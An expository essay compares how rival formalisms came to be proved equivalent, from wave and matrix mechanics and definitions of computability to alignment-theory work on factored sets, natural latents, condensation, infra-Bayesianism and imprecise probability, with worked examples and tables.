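In *Schrödinger and the genesis of wave mechanics*, the historian Jürgen Renn argues that neither the shared physical problems nor the shared mathematics is enough to explain how two such different theories came to complement each other. Blum and Jähnert answer that both theories grew out of the same older knowledge of how radiation is related to motion. If they are right, the agreement of 1926 is less surprising than it looks.

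In the two mathematical failures, people did not share a target. They disagreed in one case about whether a machine receives a real number exactly or through approximations, and in the other about which functions a type 3 function may take as inputs. An independent target therefore seems important, but it was not enough for Schrödinger, Born and Jordan, who had the same spectra to explain and still did not arrive at one theory of radiation.

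### Agreement on worked examples

By February 1926 both Sommerfeld and Schrödinger had concluded from the matching predictions that the two quantum theories must be connected. Schrödinger therefore had a reason to look for the connection, but he did not know where to find it.

In Princeton, Kleene's success in defining one function after another in the lambda calculus persuaded Church that it was more powerful than he had thought. Within a few months of hearing about Church's definition, Turing outlined a proof that it was equivalent to his own, without first comparing the two on a series of examples.

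Formalisms can also agree on many examples and differ on others. Kleene's schemes and the continuous functionals agree on every function of type 2, an infinite class, and first differ at type 3. The two models of real computation agree on every polynomial with whole-number coefficients. For radiation, physicists had an approximate method that treated the atom as a classical vibrating charge, with amplitudes taken from the wave functions. It accounted for the emission and absorption of light, the Compton effect and Planck's law. Because the method did not depend on a full theory of the field, its success could not show which approach to the field was right.

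### Coding one formalism inside another

Gödel published his method of numbering formulas in 1931, and within six years Kleene, Church and Turing had all used similar numbering in their translations. The corresponding tool in quantum mechanics was the Riesz-Fischer theorem of 1907, which matches sequences with functions. Landsman traces the mathematics behind it to work on integral equations and infinite systems of linear equations, which began in the 1820s and was taken up by Hilbert and his students in the early 1900s. In 1924 Courant and Hilbert summarized the Göttingen methods in a textbook meant for classical physics.

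Renn doubts that mathematics that already existed can explain the unification, because it would then be astounding that this mathematics played no essential part in the discovery of either theory (quoted in Blum and Jähnert). This is a good objection to the idea that Schrödinger simply looked up the connection, since he found it through the brightness of spectral lines. It is a weaker objection to Landsman, who is explaining von Neumann's work of 1927, because von Neumann did rely on the theorem and his proof would have taken much longer without it.

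Explaining the equivalence by the translations between formalisms also risks circularity, because a proof of equivalence largely consists of translations in both directions. Where equivalence fails in the mathematical cases, translation works in only one direction. Every function of continuous functionals that Kleene's schemes define has a computable table, but the schemes cannot define some functions that have computable tables, such as the fan functional. Similarly, a machine that stores a real number x exactly can find its decimals by comparing x with fractions. It can then imitate a Turing machine working on those decimals, and so approximate any function computable that way. A Turing machine cannot imitate this machine in turn, because it cannot test exactly whether a number is zero.

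### Changing the formalisms

Physicists changed both quantum theories a great deal. According to Muller, they extended the original mathematical structures, removed parts and added new ones. They added states to matrix mechanics. They dropped the cloud of charge from wave mechanics and added probabilities and a law of change over time. Matrix mechanics also had a quantised electromagnetic field, which Muller lists among the reasons the theories were not equivalent in 1926. The unified theory of particles left out both this field and the dispute about radiation.

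Some of what the theories had in common did not come from such changes. If Taschetto and Correa da Silva (2024) are right, the commutation relation was implicit in wave mechanics before Schrödinger tried to connect the theories.

The logicians made smaller changes, and mostly for other reasons. Church abandoned most of his logic because it was inconsistent, and Gödel tightened Herbrand's definition so that one could calculate a function's values. Formalisms can therefore be equivalent without anyone adjusting them to each other.

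Adjustment also makes agreement less impressive, since anyone can make two definitions equivalent by rewriting one to match the other. Replacing the exact test for zero with an approximate one would bring the two models of real computation closer together, but numerical analysts would lose the exact arithmetic they wanted the model for. The changes to quantum mechanics are more convincing because physicists had independent reasons for them. Born introduced probabilities to describe collisions, and experimenters always found whole electrons.

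### People who knew both sides

Göttingen had one of the world's leading mathematical institutes as well as Born, Heisenberg and Jordan, and Landsman thinks this is why functional analysis and quantum theory were linked so quickly. Several people had ties to both mathematics and physics. Jordan had been an assistant to the mathematician Courant before he became Born's, and Howard (2013), in *Quantum Mechanics in Context*, calls Göttingen one of the few places that could have produced such a physicist. Hilbert had recruited Nordheim from Sommerfeld's group in Munich to help him keep up with theoretical physics. Von Neumann had learned from two of Hilbert's former students, Schmidt in Berlin and Weyl in Zürich, before he met Hilbert's circle.

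Some of this was luck. According to Duncan, in January 1926, the month Schrödinger submitted his first paper on wave mechanics, Hilbert and Courant began applying for a grant to bring von Neumann to Göttingen to work on proof theory.

Church, Kleene and Rosser worked just as closely at Princeton. But Turing outlined his proof before he joined them, and Dirac and Jordan found the transformation theory in different cities. Close contact does not guarantee equivalence either. Kleene worked on both definitions of computability at higher types, yet the two are not equivalent. Contact probably helps people find a translation sooner if one exists.

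### A framework that contains both

Jordan designed his 1927 postulates to cover four theories: matrix mechanics, wave mechanics, Dirac's algebra of "q-numbers", and an operator theory by Born and Norbert Wiener. The framework was general enough, but Duncan finds a basic flaw in it, apart from the mathematical ones. For two quantities A and B, Jordan's first postulate gives the probability of a value of A if the system "is known to have" a certain value of B, but he never specified what knowing this involves.

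Von Neumann explained how to measure the conditional probability of a result for A, given that B falls in a chosen range. One measures B on a large collection of identical systems, keeps those whose result falls in the range, and then measures A on them. The probability is the frequency of each result in the limit of a very large collection, a definition von Neumann had learned from Richard von Mises in Berlin. Both his formalism and Jordan's were meant to unify the competing versions of quantum mechanics. Duncan and Janssen note that conditional probabilities are central to both, but that the two men's views otherwise differed greatly.

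Von Neumann soon became dissatisfied with his own framework. In a 1935 letter quoted in Quanta Magazine's *In Hilbert Space, All Things Are Quantumly Possible*, he wrote, "I do not believe in Hilbert space anymore". By then he was exploring algebras of operators, which some physicists now prefer for describing black holes.

The logicians proved their definitions equivalent without a general framework, since Turing's circle of proofs leads directly from one definition to the next. A general framework can also show that two definitions differ. Longley and Normann's theory of higher-order computability, for example, covers both Kleene's schemes and the continuous functionals, and one can use it to prove that they differ.

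### The conditions compared

| Condition | Computability, 1936–37 | Quantum mechanics, 1926–32 | Functions of real numbers | Functions of type 3 | Theories of radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent target | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement on examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Coding | Both ways | Both ways | One way | One way | None found |
| Changes to fit | Few | Many | Few | Few | Few |
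| People who knew both | Yes | Yes | Yes, later | Yes | Yes |
| General framework | No | Yes | None in common use | Yes, later | No |

Coding in both directions is the only condition that was present in both successes and absent from every failure, but only because it is so close to what "equivalent" means. An independent target is the most informative of the other conditions, because both successes had one and both mathematical failures lacked one.

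### Proof and acceptance

Physicists used the translation between matrices and waves well before von Neumann made it rigorous. Muller, following Linda Wessels, dates the almost unanimous acceptance of the new theories to the Solvay conference of October 1927, though he calls that acceptance "alleged". Physicists had a practical reason to accept the translation, since Schrödinger's integrals let them calculate intensities.

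Physicists could use the integrals without agreeing on what they meant. In a 1929 textbook, Pauli rejected Schrödinger's idea of a cloud of charge but still presented Schrödinger's method as the way to get the full benefit of quantum mechanics. Born taught the same method to electrical engineers in 1932, but warned that the two wave functions have only a "virtual presence" in an atom that emits light. Landsman remarks that physicists from Dirac onwards have advanced quantum theory with little regard for the relevant mathematics.

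Gödel did not dispute the equivalence proof, but he doubted the Church-Turing thesis, which no proof of equivalence could settle.

A proof of equivalence therefore requires precise definitions and translations that work in both directions. For acceptance, the physicists also wanted correct predictions and easier calculations, and Gödel wanted an argument about the informal notion of computability that the definitions were meant to capture. Familiarity also affected acceptance. Kleene's audiences preferred recursive equations to lambda terms, and Sieg suggests that Church needed Gödel's definition to put his thesis forward publicly.

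### Hindsight and selection

Any two famous successes will have things in common, whether or not those things mattered. Suppose all six conditions are irrelevant, but each holds in 80 percent of cases, whether or not the rivals merged. The chance that a given condition holds in both successes is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so on average about four of the six would be present in both, which is roughly what the table shows. To find out whether a condition matters, we need to know how often it was present when rivals did not merge.

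Those cases are harder to find, because people forget them. Textbooks teach matrix and wave mechanics together, but few physics students hear of Born and Wiener's operator theory. Muller leaves it out of his own reconstruction of matrix mechanics, partly because physicists now regard it as a dead end. Landsman admits that his account is a winner's history. Some rivals also coexist without becoming famous for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory* describes two rigorous frameworks for quantum field theory, one rooted in von Neumann's algebras and the other in Schwartz's theory of distributions. Mathematicians can translate between them only under extra assumptions.

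Successes also become tidier as people retell them. Muller lists more than forty authors who repeat the claim that the quantum theories were equivalent in 1926 and that Schrödinger proved it. A list of conditions for unification based on their version would leave out the six years of changes.

The two successes are also not independent. Hilbert helped pose the problem that Church and Turing solved, and his school developed the mathematics that von Neumann used. Von Neumann worked in both fields, and his talk at Princeton introduced Kleene to Gödel's theorems. The two successes are therefore weaker evidence for a general law than two from unrelated fields would be.

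Researchers also drew the boundaries of both successes partly in retrospect. In 1926 the founders of quantum mechanics considered radiation an integral part of their problem. The unification looks complete because later physicists assigned that unsolved part to quantum electrodynamics. In computability, the famous agreement is about functions of whole numbers. Turing's 1936 paper was about computable real numbers, and he intended to go on to functions of a real variable, where definitions still disagree.

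## Alignment theory: factored sets and causal graphs, natural latents and condensation

Researchers in agent foundations have proved translation theorems for two pairs of formalisms. In the first pair, causal graphs and factored sets both describe which variables depend on which. In the second, natural latents and condensation are both theories of the concepts that different minds could share. Shared concepts matter for alignment because people cannot check an AI system's goals unless they can translate the concepts it uses to represent them.

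### Causal graphs

In a causal graph, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others use the term, each variable is a node, arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and the arrows never form a cycle. Let X and Y be two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let V be their *exclusive-or*, which is 0 if the flips are equal and 1 if they differ. The graph is X → V ← Y.

*d-separation* is a rule for reading independence off such a graph. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed. A variable where two arrows of the path meet head to head, as they do at V, closes the path unless we know that variable or something it affects. Any other variable between the two ends closes the path only if we know it. So X and Y are d-separated at first, but not once we know V. This is correct, because if we know that the flips are equal, we can work out Y from X.

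The main theorem about d-separation is that two variables are d-separated, given some others, exactly when they are independent given those others in *every* probability distribution that fits the graph. A particular distribution can have other independences by coincidence. For example, if both coins are fair, V is 0 half the time whatever X is, so X and V are independent even though an arrow connects them.

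### Finite factored sets

Pearl's method starts from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that the list may be wrong, for example if a doctor has misidentified a symptom. Garrabrant starts instead from a finite set of possible outcomes. Any question with one answer for each outcome counts as a variable.

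A *factorisation* is a set of variables for which every combination of values picks out exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorisation of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. So do X and V, and Y and V. For example, "the first flip is 1 and the flips differ" picks out 10.

The factors stand for independent sources of randomness. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If X and Y are the factors, the history of X is {X}, the history of Y is {Y}, and the history of V is {X, Y}. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so X comes before V.

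New information can make factors depend on each other. If we learn that V is 0, only 00 and 11 remain. Each flip can still be 0 or 1, but the two can no longer vary separately. Garrabrant therefore requires that the values of the factors in a history combine freely with the values of all the other factors. Given V, the histories of X and Y both grow to {X, Y}, so the two flips are no longer structurally independent, which agrees with d-separation.

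### The theorem about product distributions

A *product distribution* on a finite factored set is one in which the factors are independent. Garrabrant proved that, for any variables X, Y and Z on the set, X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are independent given Z under every product distribution.

The exclusive-or shows why a single distribution is not enough. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that X is 0 and 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be the same for Y. Both X and V are 0 with probability a₀b₀. If they are independent, then

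a₀b₀ = a₀(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)

Because a₀ + a₁ = 1, this simplifies to a₁b₀ = a₁b₁. So unless X is constant, X and V are independent only if the other coin, Y, is fair. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) use the same example in *Factored space models* but bias the wrong coin. They write that the independence disappears if X is 0 with probability 51 percent, but it remains if Y is fair. The slip does not affect the theorem.

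One direction of the proof is easy, because variables that depend on separate sources of randomness must be independent. For the other direction, Garrabrant treated probabilities like a₀ and b₀ as unknowns in a polynomial. If an independence holds for all their values, the polynomials on the two sides are identical and so have the same algebraic factors. The polynomial for all four outcomes is (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), which splits into a part for each coin. The polynomial for V = 0 is a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which does not split, reflecting that the coins are dependent once V = 0 is known.

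Structural independence is defined without reference to probabilities. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) treats d-separation similarly, describing what it establishes in deterministic terms before adding any assumptions about probability.

### Inferring which variable came first

Garrabrant mainly used the theorem to infer the order of events from statistics. Suppose someone sends a bit X, which is 0 seven times in ten, through a channel that flips one bit in ten at random. Y is the bit that arrives, and V is 1 if the channel flipped the bit and 0 otherwise. V is 1 with probability 0.1 whatever X is, but it depends on Y, since the channel has flipped about 5 percent of the 0s that arrive and 21 percent of the 1s.

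From the independence of X and V, and the fact that V varies, one can infer that X came before Y:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or V.
2. X and V are independent, so their histories share no factor. The whole history of X is therefore in the history of Y.
3. By the same argument with X and V exchanged, the whole history of V is in the history of Y.
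4. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, and X does not depend on that factor. The history of Y is therefore larger than the history of X.

A graph of X and Y alone cannot settle the order, because X → Y and Y → X both fit the data. If someone adds V as a third node, Pearl's method also finds the direction, provided there are no hidden causes. Garrabrant's method considers all fifteen variables that can be defined on the four outcomes, so nobody has to think of V.

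The inference assumes that the independence of X and V is not a coincidence. For two independent fair coins, any two of X, Y and V are independent. No factored set has all three independences as part of its structure, so at least one must be a coincidence, but the probabilities alone are not enough to determine which.

### Translating graphs into factored spaces

*Factored space models* also contains a translation from any causal graph to a factored set. Each node gets one factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. For the graph rain → wet grass, one factor determines whether it rains, another whether the grass gets wet if it rains, and a third whether the grass gets wet if it does not rain. The state of the grass is given by whichever of these last two factors applies. Garrabrant and colleagues proved three things about the translation:

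- A distribution fits the graph exactly when some product distribution on the factored set produces it.
- Nodes are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent.
- One node is an ancestor of another (a direct or indirect cause) exactly when it comes before it.

The older theorem about d-separation is therefore a special case of the theorem about structural independence. As with the two models of computation on real numbers, there is no general translation back. Suppose that X lists the energies of all the molecules in a gas, Y is its temperature and Z is the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. The reading depends on X and Y together, but it is independent of the energies once we know the temperature, and of the temperature once we know the energies, since the temperature can be calculated from them. No graph has d-separations that match this pattern exactly, because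 if Z is d-separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then it is d-separated from both together. In a factored set, however, Y is constant once we know X, so its history given X is empty and shares no factor with the history of Z.

An older rule, D-separation with a capital D, deals with some of these cases. As *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) explains, one first adds everything the known variables determine to the set of known variables, then looks for open paths as usual. Garrabrant and colleagues write that this rule fails for the thermometer too. That seems too strong, because knowing X would add Y to the known variables, leaving nothing to learn about Y. The exclusive-or is a clearer counterexample. Suppose we add a node W, a noisy copy of X, so that X → W, and we know V and Y. We can then work out X, so learning W adds nothing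 to what we know about X. D-separation does not detect this, because it covers only nodes determined by their direct causes, and X has no causes in the graph.

Causal graphs have their own advantages. They can represent an intervention, in which someone sets a variable's value directly, by deleting the arrows into that variable. The three results about the translation cover probabilities, independence and order, but not interventions. Causal graphs can also have continuous variables, whereas the theorem about structural independence requires a finite set of outcomes.

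Garrabrant developed conditional structural independence as an analogue of d-separation, so their agreement is less surprising than the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions of computability.

### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. One example is a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

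Take a coin of unknown bias and flip it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. A *natural latent* meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. If we know the bias, the first 500 flips do not help us predict the others.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂. Either half of the flips gives an estimate of the bias that is usually within a few percentage points.

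Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. Let Λ be the mediating latent and M the redundant one. We can calculate M from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two calculated values of M are also independent. But the two values are always equal, and equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant, so M is fixed once we know Λ.

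For the question about Alice and Bob, they assume that both latents are mediators. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. If hers is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ is trivially a mediator, so the guarantee requires that X₁ determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, which makes her latent redundant.

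The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain extra information. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

#### Approximate natural latents

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Let H(M | Λ) be the average uncertainty about M that remains when we know Λ. Let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the information that X₁ and X₂ carry about each other when we know Λ. Then

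H(M | Λ) ≤ H(M | X₁) + H(M | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. The batches are independent given the bias, so the last term is zero. The bias therefore determines the first batch's majority to within 0.058 bits. A direct calculation puts the remaining uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

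Wentworth and Lorell also describe the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times as an approximate natural latent. This needs some care, because a coin's exact bias is a real number and no finite number of flips reveals all its digits, so only a rounded bias can be redundant. If we round to the nearest tenth, coins with biases of 0.46 and 0.54 get the same value, so even when we know that value, many heads in one half of the flips make heads more likely in the other. Finer rounding improves mediation but makes the rounded value harder to recover. More flips do not remove the trade-off, because they also reveal finer differences between coins.

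Some observations have no natural latent. In the noisy channel example, the bit sent and the bit received can take any combination of values, so only a constant can be a function of each bit alone, and a constant does not explain why the bits usually agree.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a theory of concepts called *condensation* in 2025. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, and each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the text the clerk has to fetch, whichever questions the visitor asks.

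In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The length of a notebook is its uncertainty in bits, given the notebooks that have all of its tags and more. (The clerk always has those at hand, so there is no need to repeat what is in them.)

Ordinary data compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, but answering a single question may require unpacking everything. With condensation, a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls this property "local relevance".

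Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then drawn with equal probability from two words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three filing systems.

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
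| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A condensation is *perfect* if its cost is the least possible for every set of questions, as it is when all three words share the topic notebook. Two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree in this sense: for any set of tags, the collection of all notebooks with at least those tags in one condensation determines the corresponding collection in the other. As Kirchner notes, the two condensations can still distribute the information differently within a collection.

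Perfect condensation is not always possible. Demski attributes this to interaction information, which can be negative. One example is two fair coins, X and Y, and their exclusive-or, V. Each variable contains one bit and any two contain two bits, so no two share any information and shared notebooks would have to be empty. The three separate notebooks would then contain three bits in total, but the three variables together contain only two.

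### How natural latents and condensation are related

For two variables, a perfect condensation and an exact natural latent are equivalent. If Λ is a natural latent of X₁ and X₂, we can put Λ in a notebook with both tags, and X₁ and X₂ in notebooks of their own. Answering a question about X₁ then requires H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) bits of information, which is the joint entropy of Λ and X₁. Because X₁ determines Λ, this equals H(X₁), the least possible. A question about both variables requires H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) + H(X₂ | Λ) bits, which by mediation is also the least possible.

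Conversely, suppose that a condensation of X₁ and X₂ is perfect. The notebooks for each variable then contain no more information than the variable itself, so each variable alone determines the shared notebook. The total amount that must be read to recover both variables can be minimal only if the remaining notebooks are independent given the shared one. The shared notebook is therefore a natural latent.

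With more variables, a natural latent still gives a condensation, and if the latent is only approximate, the excess cost is at most the sum of its two errors. But a condensation may have structure that a single natural latent cannot represent. Suppose words 1 and 2 in Kirchner's example are also either both singular or both plural, while word 3 has no number. The topic alone no longer explains everything words 1 and 2 have in common. The topic and number together would, but word 3 does not reveal the number. So the three words have no natural latent, while a condensation can add a notebook for the number, tagged for words 1 and 2. The topic and number together meet a weaker redundancy condition, since any two of the three words reveal both. Every perfect condensation gives a latent of this weaker kind, made up of all its shared notebooks.

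Proofs of these connections appeared in March 2026. Natural latents are the special case of condensation in which there is only one shared notebook, so the result that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of the agreement between condensations.

The agreement between perfect condensations does not cover everything that Wentworth and Lorell proved, because Bob's latent may be a bad condensation. For example, if he uses X₁ as the shared notebook, answering a question about X₂ alone requires fetching all of X₁. Eisenstat's more general *objectivity theorem* comes closer to covering their result. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) outlines the theorem as an inequality for any two models with latent variables. It bounds the uncertainty about latents in one model given latents in the other, with terms for how hard it is to reconstruct latents from observations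 and how far the independence conditions fail. The inequality for M and Λ has the same two kinds of terms.

The theories also share a difficulty with single observations. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 percent of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Demski says the notebook with all the tags would contain the bias. But to answer a question about a single flip, a clerk has to fetch one bit for the bias and 0.47 bits for the flip, although the flip itself contains only one bit. The extra 0.47 bits are the redundancy error, the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one flip. Wentworth and Lorell reduce the error by grouping observations into large batches. Eisenstat's more recent work on *almost perfect condensation* requires only that a latent be recoverable from a sufficiently large group of the observations it affects.

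### Whether the theories arose independently

Wentworth was already discussing a research plan based on natural abstractions in May 2022, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, which explains the idea through two pictures that share some lines, was public by May 2024. Eisenstat's paper came out the following year and acknowledged the similarity.

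Eisenstat's aims differed somewhat from Wentworth's. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent the world, and prefers to explain how agents can share concepts without assuming this. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation does not reflect this difference, since it also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to isomorphism.

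So the two theories have separate mathematical definitions, but their authors knew of each other's work, unlike Turing and Church when they developed theirs. The field is also very small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a survey of AI safety research, lists natural latents, condensation and factored space models under a single agenda, with the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full-time. Eisenstat also co-wrote *Factored space models* and developed some of the ideas that led to it.

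### Later results and a first test

Eisenstat has been looking for conditions that are weak enough to apply to interesting data but strong enough to imply agreement. In one example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice, and each die affects many observations. If the dice affect sufficiently different sets of observations, the latents in two almost perfect condensations should correspond one to one. This also requires some rule against empty latents, since otherwise a constant latent could be added to one model and not the other.

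Without clear separation, the match is looser. In a random walk, each position is one random step up or down from the last. One can summarise the walk by its position at a few chosen times, then repeatedly add times in between. Two people who choose different times will have no latents that correspond exactly, but a few of one person's latents approximately determine each of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best result possible in such cases. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat presented a theorem that two models of this general kind are approximately isomorphic under "natural information-theoretic hypotheses".

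Kirchner applied the scoring rule to small language models, with code written mostly by Claude. The experiments compared three ways of extracting concepts from a model's internal activity: *sparse autoencoders*, which look for features that are active only occasionally; principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation; and random directions. Sparse autoencoders scored best on artificial data with known concepts and on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis scored best when the model had to recognise which of fifty words was being repeated. With four yes-or-no features to encode the word, the autoencoder picked out individual words, while principal component analysis divided the fifty words into large groups.

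These results show that the score can rank methods, but Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations agree. One test would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and compare the concepts they find.

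## Alignment theory: infra-Bayesianism, imprecise probability and AIXI

An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a list of hypotheses, and most guarantees about its performance assume one of them is true. If none is, the agent can become confident in a false one. Suppose it thinks a coin lands heads either 40 or 70 percent of the time, but the coin is fair. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1. The agent will then pay 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands tails, and will keep losing an average of 5 cents per ticket however many flips it sees.

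A longer list may not help if the world contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H, and if Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. Finding a natural class that avoids this is the *grain of truth problem*, which is still open.

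AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe the environment only in part, such as "the chance of heads is between 40 and 70 percent". A fair coin fits this hypothesis. The agent values a bet at its lowest expected value under the hypothesis. For a ticket that pays one dollar on tails, that is 30 cents, so the agent would not pay 55 cents for it.

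### AIXI

In each round AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives each computable environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. If one environment needs ten more bits than another, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all the environments and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in ν.

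AIXI is optimal only in a limited sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. This follows almost directly from the definition. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not among the environments that the first one's weighting covers.

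### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each either black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Let b be the unknown chance that it is black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. There are four bets with the same prize:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
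| B | black | b | 0 |
| C | red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single probability distribution gives both preferences. If A is better than B, then red must be more likely than black. If D is better than C, then black or yellow must be more likely than red or yellow, and subtracting the chance of yellow from both sides shows that black must be more likely than red.

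Someone who compares bets by their worst cases has both preferences, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. This person's beliefs are a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in it. The urn could contain from 0 to 60 black balls, which gives 61 distributions, and the credal set also includes all their weighted averages. Including these averages never changes a worst case, because the expected value of a bet changes linearly with b and so is lowest at one end of the range.

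### Credal sets and lower expectations

The worst-case expected value of a bet f is its *lower expectation*, written E(f). When there are finitely many outcomes, every lower expectation has three properties:

- E(f) is at least the smallest possible payoff of f.
- Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number multiplies E(f) by the same number.
- E(f + g) is at least E(f) + E(g).

The third can be a strict inequality. In Ellsberg's urn the bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case, but together they make bet D, which is worth 2/3 of the prize.

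Conversely, any rule for valuing bets that has these properties comes from exactly one credal set. The set consists of every distribution P under which the expected value of each bet f is at least E(f). For the urn, the value of A requires the chance of drawing red to be at least 1/3, and the value of D requires the chance of drawing a colour other than red to be at least 2/3. The chance of red is therefore exactly 1/3. The value of B adds no constraint, since every chance is at least 0.

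Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around this correspondence in a 1991 book. The two sides are fully equivalent as they stand, provided that sets with the same closed convex hull are treated as a single set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses a third equivalent description, the set of gambles that an agent would accept because their expected gain is not negative even in the worst case. With the urn, the agent would accept a gamble that wins 2 on red and loses 1 on the other colours, since its expected gain is exactly zero. It would refuse one that wins 2 on black and loses 1 otherwise.

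### From preferences to credal sets

Walley's correspondence starts from numerical values. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, started from preferences alone. They considered options that give a lottery for each possible state of the world, and proved that someone's preferences satisfy a certain list of conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that the person ranks every option f by

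min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C

If the person is not indifferent between all options, C is unique.

Most of the conditions also appear in ordinary expected utility theory. The important change is to the condition called *independence*. Suppose we toss a fair coin, play bet A if it lands heads, and bet on yellow if it lands tails. The combined chance of winning is half that of C, or 1/6 in the worst case. If we replace A with B, it is half that of D, or 1/3. So the person prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B. Ordinary independence forbids this, since both mixtures make the same bet on tails. Gilboa and Schmeidler required the preference to stay the same only if the prize on tails does not depend on the colour of the ball. Such a prize adds the same amount to both worst cases.

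They also added the condition that hedging by mixing two equally good options never makes things worse. For example, black and yellow are equally good bets, each with a worst-case chance of winning of 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

The theorem proves that a list of conditions is equivalent to a decision rule, and economists had to weaken expected utility theory to get it. If ordinary independence holds, C contains only one distribution and the rule reduces to expected utility. The theorem requires the person's preferences over many options, not just Ellsberg's four, because the preferences over those four fit any range for b with 1/3 strictly inside it. Someone who is sure that b is between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, would have the same preferences.

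The same credal set can support more than one decision rule. Truman Bewley proposed that one option is better than another only if every distribution in the set agrees, which can leave two options unranked. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives conditions under which a single set of distributions and a single utility function produce both Bewley's rule and the worst-case rule. This connects the two theories but does not make them equivalent. Bewley's rule describes the choices a person can justify to anyone, and the worst-case rule describes the choices the person makes when no such justification is available.

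### Updating on new information

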